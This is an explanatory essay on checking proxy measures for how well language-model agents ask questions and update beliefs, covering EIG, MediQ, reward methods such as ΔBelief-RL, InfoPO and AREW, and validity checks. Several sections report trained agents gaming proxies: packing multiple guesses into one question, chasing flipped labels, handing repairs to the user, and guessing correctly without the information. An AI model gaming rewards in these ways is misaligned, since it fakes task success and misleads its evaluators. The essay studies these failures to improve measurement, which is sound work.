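In Guess Who?, an increase of just 0.065 bits of EIG per question went with a 15-percentage-point rise in Llama's success rate. In Battleship, an increase more than three times as large barely affected the score. EIG was a much better guide to success in Guess Who?, which makes sense because identifying the hidden character is the whole task and the agent can learn about the character only by asking questions.

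However, the EIG scores understate how much the agent learned. GPT-4o's final version scored 0.506 bits per question, or about 4 bits over eight questions. By Fano's inequality, naming one of 100 equally likely characters with 90% success takes at least 5.5 bits. The scores are probably too low because the calculation assumed more wrong answers than GPT-5, the answerer, gave. They could still identify the better questions, since the same assumption applied to every candidate.

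Researchers had already found this gap between component scores and overall performance in dialogue systems for tasks such as booking a hotel. These systems often have separate components that interpret the user's sentence, keep track of the request, choose the next action and write the reply. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, combined different components into complete systems and tested them in whole conversations. Scores for single components on single turns did not always agree with the performance of the complete system. A component that does well on clean test inputs may do badly when the component before it makes mistakes, just as an agent that asks a good question gains little if it misreads the answer.

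### Right answers without the information

The task results used so far to judge the proxy can also be misleading, because an agent can succeed without the information it was supposed to seek.

This happens often in MediQ. The table gives Huang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on each of the three question sets.

| Set | Accuracy with the opening information | Accuracy with the full record |
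|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | 69% | 91% |
| MedQA, development set | 60% | 88% |
| MedQA, test set | 58% | 86% |

Much of the value of good questions doesn't show up in overall accuracy when a test includes many cases that the agent would get right anyway. Suppose an agent gets 60% of cases right without asking questions, and better questions raise its success rate on the other 40% from 20% to 70%. Its overall accuracy rises from 68% to 88%, a gain of only 20 points, compared with 50 points in the cases where questions matter. A weak correlation between question quality and accuracy on such a test is therefore poor evidence that the quality measure is bad.

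Guessing can also make an agent appear to improve at seeking information when it hasn't. Zou and colleagues (2026) saw rewards rise during training while their indicators of question quality stayed roughly flat. In the MediQ experiment described earlier, training raised accuracy even more when every reply to the agent's questions was "Unknown" than when the replies were real, so most or all of the improvement did not depend on real replies.

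Logic problems with only two possible answers let us estimate the effect of guessing. If an agent is always right when it has sufficient information and flips a coin otherwise, then

accuracy = sufficiency + (1 − sufficiency) ÷ 2

With three facts missing, Qwen3-30B had sufficient information in 27.5% of games, so the formula predicts about 64% accuracy. Its actual accuracy was 61.8%. GPT-5 had sufficient information in 95.5% of games, so the formula predicts 98%, and its actual accuracy was 97.3%. The two models differ by 68 points in sufficiency but only about 36 in accuracy, because guessing cuts the gap roughly in half.

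The formula doesn't fit every model. Qwen3-Next-80B had sufficient information in 17.3% of these games and was right in only 28.3%, far below what coin flips would give. It must have failed in some other way, such as by not giving a valid answer. Neither score identifies the cause.

The most extreme case is in the gene-regulation tasks, where the agent must say whether a marker gene ends up active or inactive. With three facts missing, Qwen3-4B-Thinking obtained sufficient information in 1% of games but gave the right answer in 53%. Judged by accuracy alone, it might seem to have solved about half the problems.

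### Keeping the opening fixed and changing the answer

Huang and colleagues run each problem with every possible hidden answer, which also makes guessing less useful. The opening information is the same in every version, so the agent can't tell from it which version it is playing.

Suppose an opening complaint fits four diagnoses, and 70% of real patients with that complaint have bronchitis. An agent that always says "bronchitis" without asking anything would be right for 70% of them. But if the tester creates one patient for each diagnosis, all with the same complaint, that agent is right for only one in four. To do better, it has to ask a question that tells the patients apart and change its diagnosis according to the reply.

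The logic set has 600 problems, each with one version where the statement is true and one where it is false. The 370 clinical problems have 1,595 versions in total. The mathematics problems have only one version each, but a guess is unlikely to be right because the answer is a number.

This design removes the advantage of knowing which answer is most common, but an agent can still guess correctly by luck. With two versions, an agent that ignores the replies gets half of them right, as the gene-regulation results show. Testers therefore still need final sufficiency, or at least the score of an agent that asks nothing, to tell what the questions contributed.

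Giving every diagnosis equal weight also changes what the accuracy means, because a rare disease then counts as much as a common one, although a good doctor should consider how common each disease is. An agent that does so when choosing its questions may look worse than it would in a clinic. A tester who wants to predict results for real patients should therefore also report accuracy with each version weighted by how often it occurs.

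Creating the versions requires rules that match findings to answers, which decision trees provide in the clinical tasks. MediQ's cases each describe a single patient, so changing the diagnosis would mean rewriting the record in a medically plausible way.

Among such cases, a tester could instead count only those that the agent gets wrong from the opening information. This removes many of the cases where questions can't help, but one attempt isn't enough to find them. Suppose an agent's answers vary, so that it is right half the time on a certain kind of case. After one attempt, the tester would classify half of these cases as needing questions. On a second attempt, with questions, the agent would get half of those right by chance, and the tester would wrongly credit the questions. Testers can avoid this by having the agent attempt every case several times without questions, then comparing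 its average accuracy with its accuracy after questions.

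## What happens when agents are trained on a proxy?

Most of the evidence so far comes from agents that were not trained to score well on the proxy. Such agents have few ways to get a high score other than asking good questions. Training changes this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each update makes the choices that earned more reward than usual more likely. If some trick raises the score without improving the ability, training can find it, and the correlation that justified the proxy can disappear.

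For example, the number of new clinical facts in a patient's replies may be a fair measure of how good an agent's questions are, if the agent was not trained on that number. But an agent rewarded for each new fact may learn to start every case by asking for the patient's whole medical history, even when most of it is irrelevant.

Researchers accept the risk of training on a proxy because the task outcome provides so little feedback. A game of 20 Questions gives one result for up to 20 questions. If the agent loses, training on the outcome alone discourages its best question as much as its worst, whereas a proxy can give the better question a higher score.

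### Paying for a rise in belief

The most direct approach is to reward the agent whenever a reply raises its belief in the truth. Auzina and colleagues used this method, which they call ΔBelief-RL, to train Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B to play 20 Questions. They trained the models on 1,000 secret words and tested them on 433 others, with Qwen3-14B answering the questions. Both models first learned from example turns by Gemini 2.0 Flash, because Qwen3-1.7B never won without that step.

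The reward for each turn is

reward = result of the game + λ × rise in log belief − penalties

where a fall in belief counts as zero. Winning is worth 2 points to every turn of the game, each turn costs 0.05 and a repeated question costs 1. The weight λ sets how much the proxy counts.

| Model | Example games only | Plus outcome reward | Plus outcome and belief reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.97% | 16.54% | 24.80% |
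| Qwen3-4B | 13.34% | 24.36% | 33.72% |

Both trained versions of the 4B model beat the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which won 14.35% of games without special training. With eight attempts at each word, the 4B model's lead over outcome-only training shrinks from 9.4 points to 4.9 (64.0% against 59.1% of words guessed at least once). So part of the gain comes from more reliably finding words the model could already find.

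The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the belief reward, because StarPO, the outcome-only method, gives every turn of a game the same credit, while ΔBelief-RL compares each turn with the same turn in other games. The 4B model also scores 35.65% elsewhere in the paper. The spread that Auzina and colleagues report seems to come from repeating the test, not the training.

Training worked best with a weight of 0.1 on the proxy and collapsed at 0.5 and above, probably because the change in log belief on a single turn was so large, ranging from about −22 to 24. At a weight of 0.1, the largest rise adds 2.4 points, which is already more than a win does. At 0.5, it adds 12. If these are natural logarithms, a rise of 24 means that the probability grew about 26-billion-fold, so it must have started near zero, where probabilities are hardest to measure well.

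It is also unclear why the method works. In the 4B model, belief in the secret word rose faster during games after training with the belief reward, while outcome-only training barely changed it. In the 1.7B model, the curves for all the versions looked the same, yet the belief reward still added 8.3 points to the success rate. Auzina and colleagues conclude that the method is particularly effective for models with better-calibrated beliefs, but the success rates hardly support this, since the smaller model gained almost as much. Perhaps the reward helped the 1.7B model choose better questions without making its belief rise faster on average. There may also be a difference that the curves don't show, if each point averages only the games still in progress, because each won game then drops out just when the model's belief is highest.

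The models may also win some games by putting several guesses into one question. In two sample games, both with the secret word "honeycrisp", the 1.7B model asked about a sweet apple "like a Fuji apple or a Honeycrisp apple", and the 4B model asked a question that named three kinds of apple. The answerer ended the game each time, and the model won. Two games can't establish how common this was, and training only on outcomes would also reward it, because the loophole is in the rule for winning. Counting only wins in which the last question named a single thing would show how much the loophole matters.

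### Paying for replies that change the next action

A belief reward requires the right answer during training, and many requests don't have a single right answer. InfoPO, the training method by Kong and colleagues, needs no answer because it pays for replies that change what the agent does next. After the agent has asked, heard the reply and acted, the method calculates the probability of that same action twice, once with the real reply in the conversation and once with the words "No information found" in its place. The reward is the average over the action's tokens of

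log(probability with the reply ÷ probability without it)

Suppose the agent asks a customer where they want to fly from, hears "Boston", and sends a ten-token search that contains the word. If the reply raises the probability of "Boston" from 0.05 to 0.9 and changes no other token's probability, that token contributes ln 18, or 2.89, and the reward is 0.29. If the same word appears in a 50-token message, the reward is only 0.06, although the agent learned the same amount.

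The reward also doesn't depend on whether the change was right. An agent that misreads a date and searches for the wrong day receives as much reward as one that reads it correctly. An agent could also be rewarded for asking about something irrelevant, such as the name of the customer's dog, and using the answer in its next message. Kong and colleagues report that high rewards were concentrated on turns relevant to the task, so this doesn't seem to have happened much in their experiments.

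They also prove that the average reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, which is the number of bits that one carries about the other. But the proof replaces "No information found" with an average over all the replies the user might have given. The actual reward is higher whenever the agent would react differently to "No information found" than it does on average to real replies. For example, if a user answers "OK" to everything, the replies carry no information. But the agent still earns a reward for going ahead after an "OK", because it would probably have asked again after reading "No information found".

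InfoPO limits the damage by relying on the proxy mainly when the outcome can't help. Like ΔBelief-RL, it compares a group of attempts at the same task. If all of them get the same result, the outcome gives no reason to prefer one to another. The method therefore multiplies the proxy's contribution by

β ÷ (1 + e^(σ/T))

where σ is the standard deviation of the results in the group, and β and T are constants. The multiplier is largest when all the results are equal and shrinks as they spread out. This helps with hard tasks, where an agent may ask good questions and still fail every time. But the results are also equal when every attempt succeeds, and then the proxy alone keeps pushing an agent that needs no correction.

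InfoPO did 14 to 16% better than methods that train on group comparisons without it, on benchmarks for clarifying requests, writing code with a user and using tools. Kong and colleagues contrast InfoPO with IGPO, which rewards a rise in the agent's belief in the right answer, much as ΔBelief-RL does. IGPO therefore withholds the reward when a reply pushes the agent towards a wrong answer, but it requires someone to supply the right answer.

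### Moving credit between turns

Zou and colleagues (2026) use a proxy in training but reward only the task outcome. Their method, AREW, labels each question and each belief update +1 (useful), −1 (not useful) or 0 (no verdict). The labels then adjust the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each choice. If a conversation has two positive labels and three negative ones, each positive step gains λ/2 and each negative step loses λ/3, where λ sets the size of the adjustment. The adjustments sum to zero, so they only move credit between the steps of one conversation. If all the labels have the same sign, AREW makes no adjustment.

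The labels are rough. In preference estimation, a question gets +1 if neither film in the pair dominates the other and −1 otherwise, as in the earlier indicator, but a repeated pair also gets −1 so that an agent can't score well by repeating a good pair. In MediQ, a question gets +1 if it is new and the patient can answer it. In FloDial, a set of troubleshooting conversations about faulty devices, a question gets +1 if the answer is "yes", 0 if it is "no" and −1 if it is "unknown". This could teach an agent to ask questions that will probably get a "yes", even though a "no" can be just as informative. The labels for updates mostly check whether the agent moved towards the truth, so the right answer must be known during training.

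The table gives the average reward, in percent, after training with the outcome alone, with labels for questions, and with labels for both questions and updates. The preference task here compares films on three attributes at a time.

| Task | Model | Outcome only | Question labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference estimation | Qwen-2.5-7B | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Preference estimation | Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0 | 73.0 | 77.7 |
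| MediQ | Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| MediQ | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 71.8 | 70.8 |
| FloDial, hard | Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |
| FloDial, hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |

Zou and colleagues tested both versions of AREW with two models on seven tasks. All 28 scores were higher than with outcome-only training, by 0.4 to 66.7 points.

Agents trained only on outcomes also learn shortcuts. In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Qwen2.5-14B had to fix phone problems with its own tools and the help of a user simulated by GPT-4o. With outcome-only training, the agent learned to leave repairs to the user and used its own tools less and less. This solved some tasks, but not problems that only the agent could fix. With AREW, the agent kept using its tools and averaged a reward of 0.50 over 70 training steps, compared with 0.20 for outcome-only training.

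### Training on random labels

AREW comes with a prediction that can be tested. For questions, Zou and colleagues show that the labels' contribution to a single small update is proportional to

2 × accuracy − 1

where accuracy is the share of labels with the right sign, counting the more influential steps more heavily. Labels therefore help if they are right more than half the time. If a tester flips each label with a probability of 50%, the accuracy is one half however good the original labels were, and the predicted contribution is zero.

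Zou and colleagues flipped labels at random while training Qwen-2.5-7B, with these results:

| Labels flipped | Preference estimation | FloDial, hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 65.0 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 30.3 | 23.3 |
| Outcome only | 18.3 | 21.3 |

On FloDial, agents trained with random labels scored only 2 points higher than agents trained on outcomes alone, roughly as the theory predicts. In preference estimation they scored 12 points higher, even though the random labels carried no information about which steps were useful.

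Luck in the choice of test cases probably doesn't explain the 12-point difference. The unrounded scores on this task are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which would fit a test of 300 cases. The standard error of the difference would then be about 3.5 points. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation. The score rose from 40.0 to 65.0 when the share of flipped labels doubled from 10% to 20%, and worse labels shouldn't help. Training also looks unstable in another version of preference estimation, where outcome-only training took Llama-3.1-8B to 55.2 with eight attributes but only to 6.0 with six. Zou and colleagues don't report repeated runs or the variation between them, so we can't tell whether the 12-point difference would appear again.

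The labels may also have an effect that the theory leaves out. Random labels push each update in a random direction, which could keep an agent trying different questions when it would otherwise settle on a poor habit. In that case, training with random labels is a better baseline than outcome-only training for judging what an agent learns from the labels. Accurate labels would still add 50 points over random labels in preference estimation and 12.7 on FloDial, if these single runs are typical.

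Zou and colleagues describe AREW as robust to noisy labels. It scores higher than outcome-only training in every column, but flipping 10% of the labels halved its score in one task, and flipping 40% left only 4 of the original 62 points of improvement.

### When agents chase the labels

An alternative to AREW is to add the same labels to the reward, so that each positive label increases it. With accurate labels, this worked nearly as well in preference estimation, scoring 73.7 against AREW's 80.3, a gap much smaller than the score changes in the noise test. As long as the labels are accurate, they seem to matter more than how training uses them. But when Zou and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, adding them to the reward scored 32.3 and AREW scored 65.0.

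If labels are part of the reward, ten positive labels add ten times as much reward as one, so an agent can increase its reward by collecting them whether or not it completes the task. Under AREW, by contrast, ten positive labels have no effect without a negative one.

Zou and colleagues changed a random share of the negative labels to positive to test whether agents would pursue misleading labels. They then compared how many tokens the trained agent wrote in positive and negative steps, counting steps with flipped labels as positive.

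| Negative labels turned positive | Method | Positive tokens per negative token | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Labels as reward | 5.94 | 23.3 |
| 30% | AREW | 1.58 | 30.7 |
| 50% | Labels as reward | 7.26 | 17.3 |
| 50% | AREW | 4.22 | 26.0 |

The agent rewarded for labels collected far more positive labels but did worse at the task. When half the negative labels were flipped, it scored slightly below an agent trained only on outcomes.

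Zou and colleagues conclude that direct rewards led the agent to pursue corrupted labels. But an agent can't learn which negative labels a random process will flip, so many of the positive labels it earned must have been genuine. At a 30% flip rate, we estimate that about 79% of the tokens from the reward-trained agent would have had a positive label without the flips, compared with 45% for AREW. This estimate assumes that flips hit long and short steps equally often, and it treats the published averages as overall ratios. If it is right, the reward-trained agent satisfied the original proxy more often than AREW did but still got worse results.

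### Cutting off stalled conversations

Training can also use a proxy to decide when to end a conversation. Zou and colleagues (2025) do this in a method called T3, which cuts off an episode once progress stalls. Suppose an agent asks four useful questions, then loses its way and repeats itself for six more turns. If it trains on the whole conversation, it learns mostly from repetition, and the good questions are penalized for the failure that followed. Cutting the conversation short removes the repetition.

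An agent has less to gain from inflating this proxy, because a higher score doesn't directly increase its reward. The main risk is that episodes end too soon. In the two-switch problem, a rule that stops after one turn without progress would end the episode just before the second reading, which would have given the answer, so the agent could never learn to take both readings.

### Paying for evidence in instalments

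Some belief rewards would be flawed even if every belief were measured perfectly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, worked out which behaviour maximises each of several common rewards, assuming that training succeeds completely. They found that an agent rewarded for how much its belief moves can get more reward by seeing part of the evidence a piece at a time than by seeing all of it at once.

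In their example, four hidden bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, which makes 16 possibilities. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. The total rewards are:

| Reward for each update | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes in probability | 1.875 | 3 |
| Hellinger (squared changes in the square roots) | 1.5 | 1.76 |
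| Information gain | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Brier (squared changes) | 0.94 | 0.44 |

When the reward is the sum of absolute changes in probability, learning everything at once gives 1.875. The true possibility rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16, and the other fifteen each fall from 1/16 to 0, for another 15/16 in total. When the bits arrive one at a time, each answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. The ones ruled out lose half of the total probability and the others gain it, so the reward is 1 per answer, or 3 for three answers. An agent that maximises this reward never learns the fourth bit and can only guess it.

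With information gain and the Brier reward, an agent gets no extra reward for splitting the same evidence into smaller pieces, because the expected rewards for each step add up to the difference between the initial and final uncertainty. The same is true of the log ratio for the true answer, as long as the agent is penalized when its belief in that answer falls.

ΔBelief-RL doesn't count falls in the agent's belief in the right answer, so when the evidence is noisy, it can reward several weak observations more than one decisive question. Take the coin from earlier, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. A question that identifies the coin gets a reward of 1 bit. Four separate flips get an average of 1.09 bits if only the rises count, even though the real average gain is 0.38 bits and the agent then names the right coin only 78% of the time.

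The reward for winning discourages this. At a weight of 0.1, the extra 0.09 bits add less than 0.01 points, while losing 22% of games lowers the reward by about 0.43 points if a win is worth 2. Winning still matters more at a weight of 0.5, so instalments alone can't explain why training collapsed at that weight. An agent trained only on the clipped belief reward would lack this disincentive.

Viteri and colleagues also show what can happen when an agent is rewarded for surprise. The agent can inspect a machine and learn whether its alarm will ever ring, or keep a display running that shows random digits and colours. Rewards for hard-to-predict observations favour the display, although the agent learns nothing from it. The same could happen to an agent rewarded for unpredictable replies, because random answers are hard to predict but it learns nothing from them.

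### Telling a real gain from a gamed one

Training on a proxy should raise that proxy whether or not the agent improves, so the evidence for a real gain has to come from elsewhere. Auzina and colleagues tested their agents on tasks that they had not used in training, where the score was the result of the task and not the belief in a secret word. These are the leads over outcome-only training, in percentage points:

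| Task | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a city | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Solving a murder mystery | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Customer service | 5.1 | 11.1 |

A trick for raising the probability of a secret word seems unlikely to explain all of these gains. Guessing a city is close to the training game, so the other two tasks are stronger evidence. In one customer-service case, a car vibrated because of a worn engine mount. The agent with belief rewards found the cause in ten questions. The outcome-only agent kept asking about the make and model and failed, while the simulated customer called the same car a Honda, then a Toyota, then a Honda again. The agents with belief rewards also kept their advantage in longer games. With a limit of 50 questions instead of the 20 used in training, the 4B model's lead in 20 Questions grew to 26 points.

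Changing the answerer checks whether an agent has learned the habits of one simulated user. Auzina and colleagues replaced Qwen3-14B with two larger models.

| Answerer | Example games only | With belief reward | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 13.3% | 35.7% | 22.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.5% | 37.6% | 21.2 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 31.2% | 13.7 points |

Most of the improvement remains, but the lead is more than a third smaller with Qwen3-235B, so some of it may depend on the original answerer. The comparison also leaves out the outcome-only agent, so it shows that the gain from training as a whole carries over to other answerers, but not whether the part due to the belief reward carries over.

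A second proxy not used in training can show whether an agent has improved only on the proxy it was trained on. Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate asking and updating with a rubric, and compared its ratings with the measures behind their training labels. The table shows three of the six comparisons for Qwen-2.5-7B, each giving the change from outcome-only training to AREW with both kinds of label.

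| Ability and task | Measure behind the labels | GPT-5 rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Asking, preference estimation | 0.05 to 0.83 | 0.18 to 0.67 |
| Asking, MediQ | 0.22 to 0.54 | 0.28 to 0.34 |
| Updating, FloDial | 0.13 to 0.79 | 0.50 to 0.64 |

Both measures rose in all six comparisons, which suggests that training with AREW gave the agents some real skill. But for asking questions in MediQ, the training measure more than doubled while the rubric score rose by only 0.06. We would expect this pattern if the agent had partly learned to raise the training measure without asking better questions, though the gap doesn't prove this because the two scales differ. An agent that learns what patient records usually contain can get better at asking new questions that the patient can answer, even if it hasn't learned which facts decide the diagnosis.

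MediQ accuracy still rose, from 50.5% to 61.3%. The gain may come from better questions, better updating, or better guesses from the opening information. Replacing the patient's replies with "Unknown", as Zou and colleagues did for outcome-only training, would show how much of the new accuracy depends on the replies.

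## How should a proxy be checked before it is relied on?

Training an agent on a proxy exposes many of the proxy's faults, but training is expensive. Psychologists have long had to check measures of things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They ask whether a test has construct validity, which means that its score is good evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting these benchmarks gave evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

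The six steps below apply this idea to measures of asking and updating. The early steps take little effort, and a proxy that fails one of them may not be worth testing further.

### 1. State the ability and the use

"Good at asking questions" could mean choosing the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG), getting enough information in few turns, or knowing when to stop. A model may do one of these well and another badly, so the tester has to say which one the proxy stands for. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the articles they reviewed defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. They recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately.

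How a proxy will be used determines which errors matter most. If a hospital wants to certify that an agent asks patients for the facts it needs, the proxy must not overstate the ability. If a developer wants to show that an agent can't draw confidential information out of people, the proxy must not understate it. A low score is poor evidence of inability if the test setup discourages the behaviour. In the original MediQ tests, for example, models asked no follow-up questions unless the prompt offered that option, so a test that didn't offer it would have scored their ability at zero.

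The two uses also require opposite ends of the confidence interval. Suppose an agent obtains enough information in 45 of 50 test cases. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 79% to 96%, and the hospital should plan for 79%. If another agent never extracts a secret in 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, or nearly 60 leaks in 1,000 similar conversations.

### 2. Compare the proxy with an exact measure

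On a small task, a tester can list every possible hidden fact, calculate the exact value of each question, and compare those values with the proxy's scores. This often needs no language model. The indicator for pairs of films fails this test because it gives the same score to a question worth 1 bit and one worth 0.05 bits.

The exact measure has to match the ability from the first step. If the agent must choose a treatment, the proxy should be compared with the value of information for that choice, since EIG about the patient's condition can reward questions that are irrelevant to the treatment. Some of the small tasks should also involve facts that help only in combination, like the two switches.

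As well as checking agreement on ordinary questions, the tester should include questions that an agent might ask just to raise its score, such as repeats, very broad requests and several guesses packed into one question. These may be rare in the original conversations and hardly affect the average agreement, but training can make them common.

A proxy that passes this step may still fail on large tasks, which bring new errors such as mistranslated questions and mislabelled candidates. Failing this step is more informative, because a proxy that ranks questions wrongly with eight candidates is unlikely to do better with a thousand.

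### 3. Compare the proxy with human judgment

When a task is too large for exact calculation, people can judge the questions instead. Huang and colleagues did this to check normalized EIG, using 200 moments from games of 20 Questions. For each moment, they paired the question that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking asked with one that GPT-5-mini wrote from the same history. A graduate-level annotator saw the list of candidates, the dialogue so far and the two questions in random order, and chose the question that would better narrow the possibilities. The annotator didn't know the hidden target, either question's answer or score, or which model wrote each question.

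The annotator chose the question with the higher normalized EIG in 153 of the 200 pairs, or 76.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval is about 70 to 82%. Agreement was 86.5% when the annotator was most confident and about 71% otherwise.

The proxy's accuracy may be higher or lower than its 76.5% agreement with the annotator, because the annotator also makes mistakes. If the annotator always picked the better question, the proxy would be right 76.5% of the time. If the two were equally reliable and their errors were independent, each would be right about 86% of the time (0.864² + 0.136² ≈ 0.765). If they tended to make the same mistakes, both could be less accurate than their agreement rate. A second annotator would at least show how often people agree with each other.

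The annotator and the proxy also worked from the same list of candidates, so their agreement isn't evidence that the list was good. The study left out pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.01, which were probably the hardest to judge. It tested only how the scores ranked the questions, not whether a score twice as high means twice as much information.

Most importantly, the annotator judged whether a question would narrow the possibilities, not whether it would help the agent win. Neither the annotator's judgment nor the score required looking beyond the next answer. Huang and colleagues say that normalized EIG measures something narrower than informativeness in general.

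Human judgment can also support measures that have no formula. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) developed and validated SeekBench's labels on 190 expert-annotated records of search agents, with more than 1,800 steps in total. If an agent repeats the same mistake throughout a record, those steps count as little more than one observation, so the number of records matters more than the number of steps.

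### 4. Change the answerer, the prompt and the candidates

An agent's skill doesn't change when a different program answers its questions. Its score may, and the tester needs to know by how much.

Huang and colleagues reran their gene-regulation tasks on four models with two other answerers. One chose at random among the valid replies and sometimes said "not sure", while the other chose the most helpful reply. All four models obtained sufficient information most often with the helpful answerer. But with both new answerers, final sufficiency fell by 25 to 42 percentage points as the number of missing facts rose from one to four. This decline therefore doesn't depend on the answerer, but we can't compare scores from studies that used different answerers, because the answerer affects the score.

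An answerer's mistakes can also favour one model over another. In the clinical tasks, the answerer sometimes matched a question to the wrong entry in the record. For example, it treated a question about the type of hair loss as one about how long the hair loss had lasted. A manual check of 200 replies found clear mismatches for 5% of GPT-5's questions and 9% of Qwen3-30B's. The gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, Qwen3-30B would get more credit than GPT-5 for facts it hadn't asked about.

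Checks of an answerer tend to show higher agreement if they leave out the hard cases. In 20 Questions, GPT-5-mini's answers agreed with two reference models on 99.9% of 1,669 turns, but this check included only turns on which both references gave the same definite "yes" or "no". On 300 human-labelled questions, including ambiguous ones, agreement was about 95%.

Changing the candidates can reverse the ranking of two questions. The mixed pool that Huang and colleagues use for 20 Questions has 116 animals, 92 foods, 71 places and 126 objects. The table shows the EIG of two opening questions with the full pool and after removing half the animals, assuming that all candidates are equally likely and the answers are reliable.

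| Question | Full pool | Half the animals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an animal? | 0.86 bits | 0.65 bits |
| Is it a food? | 0.77 bits | 0.83 bits |

The agent never sees a list, so neither pool is the correct one. A tester should score the same dialogues with several plausible pools and trust only the differences between agents that appear with every pool. Those differences should also hold across several plausible wordings of the agent's prompt, though testing each wording requires new dialogues.

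### 5. Predict results on new tasks and models

If a tester tries several proxies and keeps the one that best matches the results, luck probably accounts for part of the match. The remedy is to finalize the proxy's definition and then test it on tasks and models that were not used to choose it.

Even when a proxy predicts the outcome of interest, the reason may be only that capable models do well at most things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models' rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark were often as similar as their rankings on two reasoning benchmarks. A measure of question quality could therefore predict diagnostic accuracy across models without measuring the ability to ask good questions.

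The partial correlation shows how much of a link remains after allowing for general ability:

partial correlation = (r_po − r_pg × r_og) ÷ √((1 − r_pg²)(1 − r_og²))

Here r_po is the correlation between proxy and outcome, r_pg between proxy and general ability, and r_og between outcome and general ability. If these are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the partial correlation is only 0.09. The tester should also control for the number of turns, since an agent that asks more questions can gather more information without choosing better questions.

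Correcting for general ability can also remove some of the skill the tester wants to measure, because knowing what to ask may be part of what makes a model generally capable. It is best to report the correlation with and without this correction.

The scoring method can also create a correlation. Desai and colleagues found that a shared language-model judge was a better predictor of similar rankings on two benchmarks than a shared concept, such as reasoning or refusal. So if one judge rates both an agent's questions and its final answers, the two scores may correlate because of how that judge scores. Scoring the final answers with a program or an answer key avoids this.

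### How uncertain is a correlation across models?

Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between early question quality and final sufficiency in the logic problems with one missing fact. A related comparison in their study covers 14 models. If the correlation comes from the same 14, it is very uncertain.

The usual way to calculate the interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

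z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

For r = 0.60 and n = 14, z is 0.69 and the standard error is 0.30. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.10 to 1.28, which converts back to correlations of roughly 0.10 to 0.86, so the true link could be almost absent or very strong. With three missing facts, the correlation was −0.05, with an interval from about −0.57 to 0.49. Despite the gap between the two estimates, a rough test that treats them as independent can't rule out that the true correlations are equal.

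Running more games makes each model's average more precise but doesn't solve this, because there are still only 14 models. With 53 independent models, the interval around 0.60 would narrow to about 0.39 to 0.75.

Fisher's formula also assumes that the models are independent, but models from one family are not, because they often share training data and methods and so tend to have similar strengths and habits. If a developer trains all its models both to ask short, careful questions and to reason well, each new model from that developer will look like further evidence that careful questions lead to good results. The models that Huang and colleagues name come from only three developers: OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

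If the 14 models were really seven pairs of near-identical models, there would be only seven independent observations. The interval for a correlation of 0.60 would then run from −0.28 to 0.93, so we could no longer tell whether the link was positive.

Desai and colleagues deal with this problem by resampling whole families. They repeatedly draw families at random, with replacement, and recalculate the correlation using every model in the families drawn. The spread of these correlations gives the interval. Their 53 models came from 31 families, which is enough for this method to work. With only three families, the draws would mostly repeat the same few combinations, so a tester with few families gains more from adding a new family than from adding another model to an existing one.

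### 6. Change the ability and see whether the outcome follows

A proxy that predicts results may still be a bad target for improvement. To find out, the tester has to change the agent's ability and see whether the proxy and the outcome change together, for example by replacing a random quarter or half of the agent's questions with useless ones. Both the proxy and the outcome should fall, and they should fall further when half are replaced. The tester should also change something unrelated to the ability, such as how talkative the simulated patient is, and check that the proxy hardly changes.

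Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measures that a trial uses in place of the result that matters to patients. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as a well-accepted example. Lowering blood pressure brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials had amply shown that doing so reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke. Researchers testing a new blood-pressure drug therefore only needed to show that it lowered blood pressure.

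Irregular heartbeats turned out to be a dangerous surrogate for the risk of death. Patients who had them were more likely to die of heart disease, and some drugs suppressed them. The CAST trial gave 755 heart-attack patients one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and gave 743 a placebo. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial ended early, after an average of 10 months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying.

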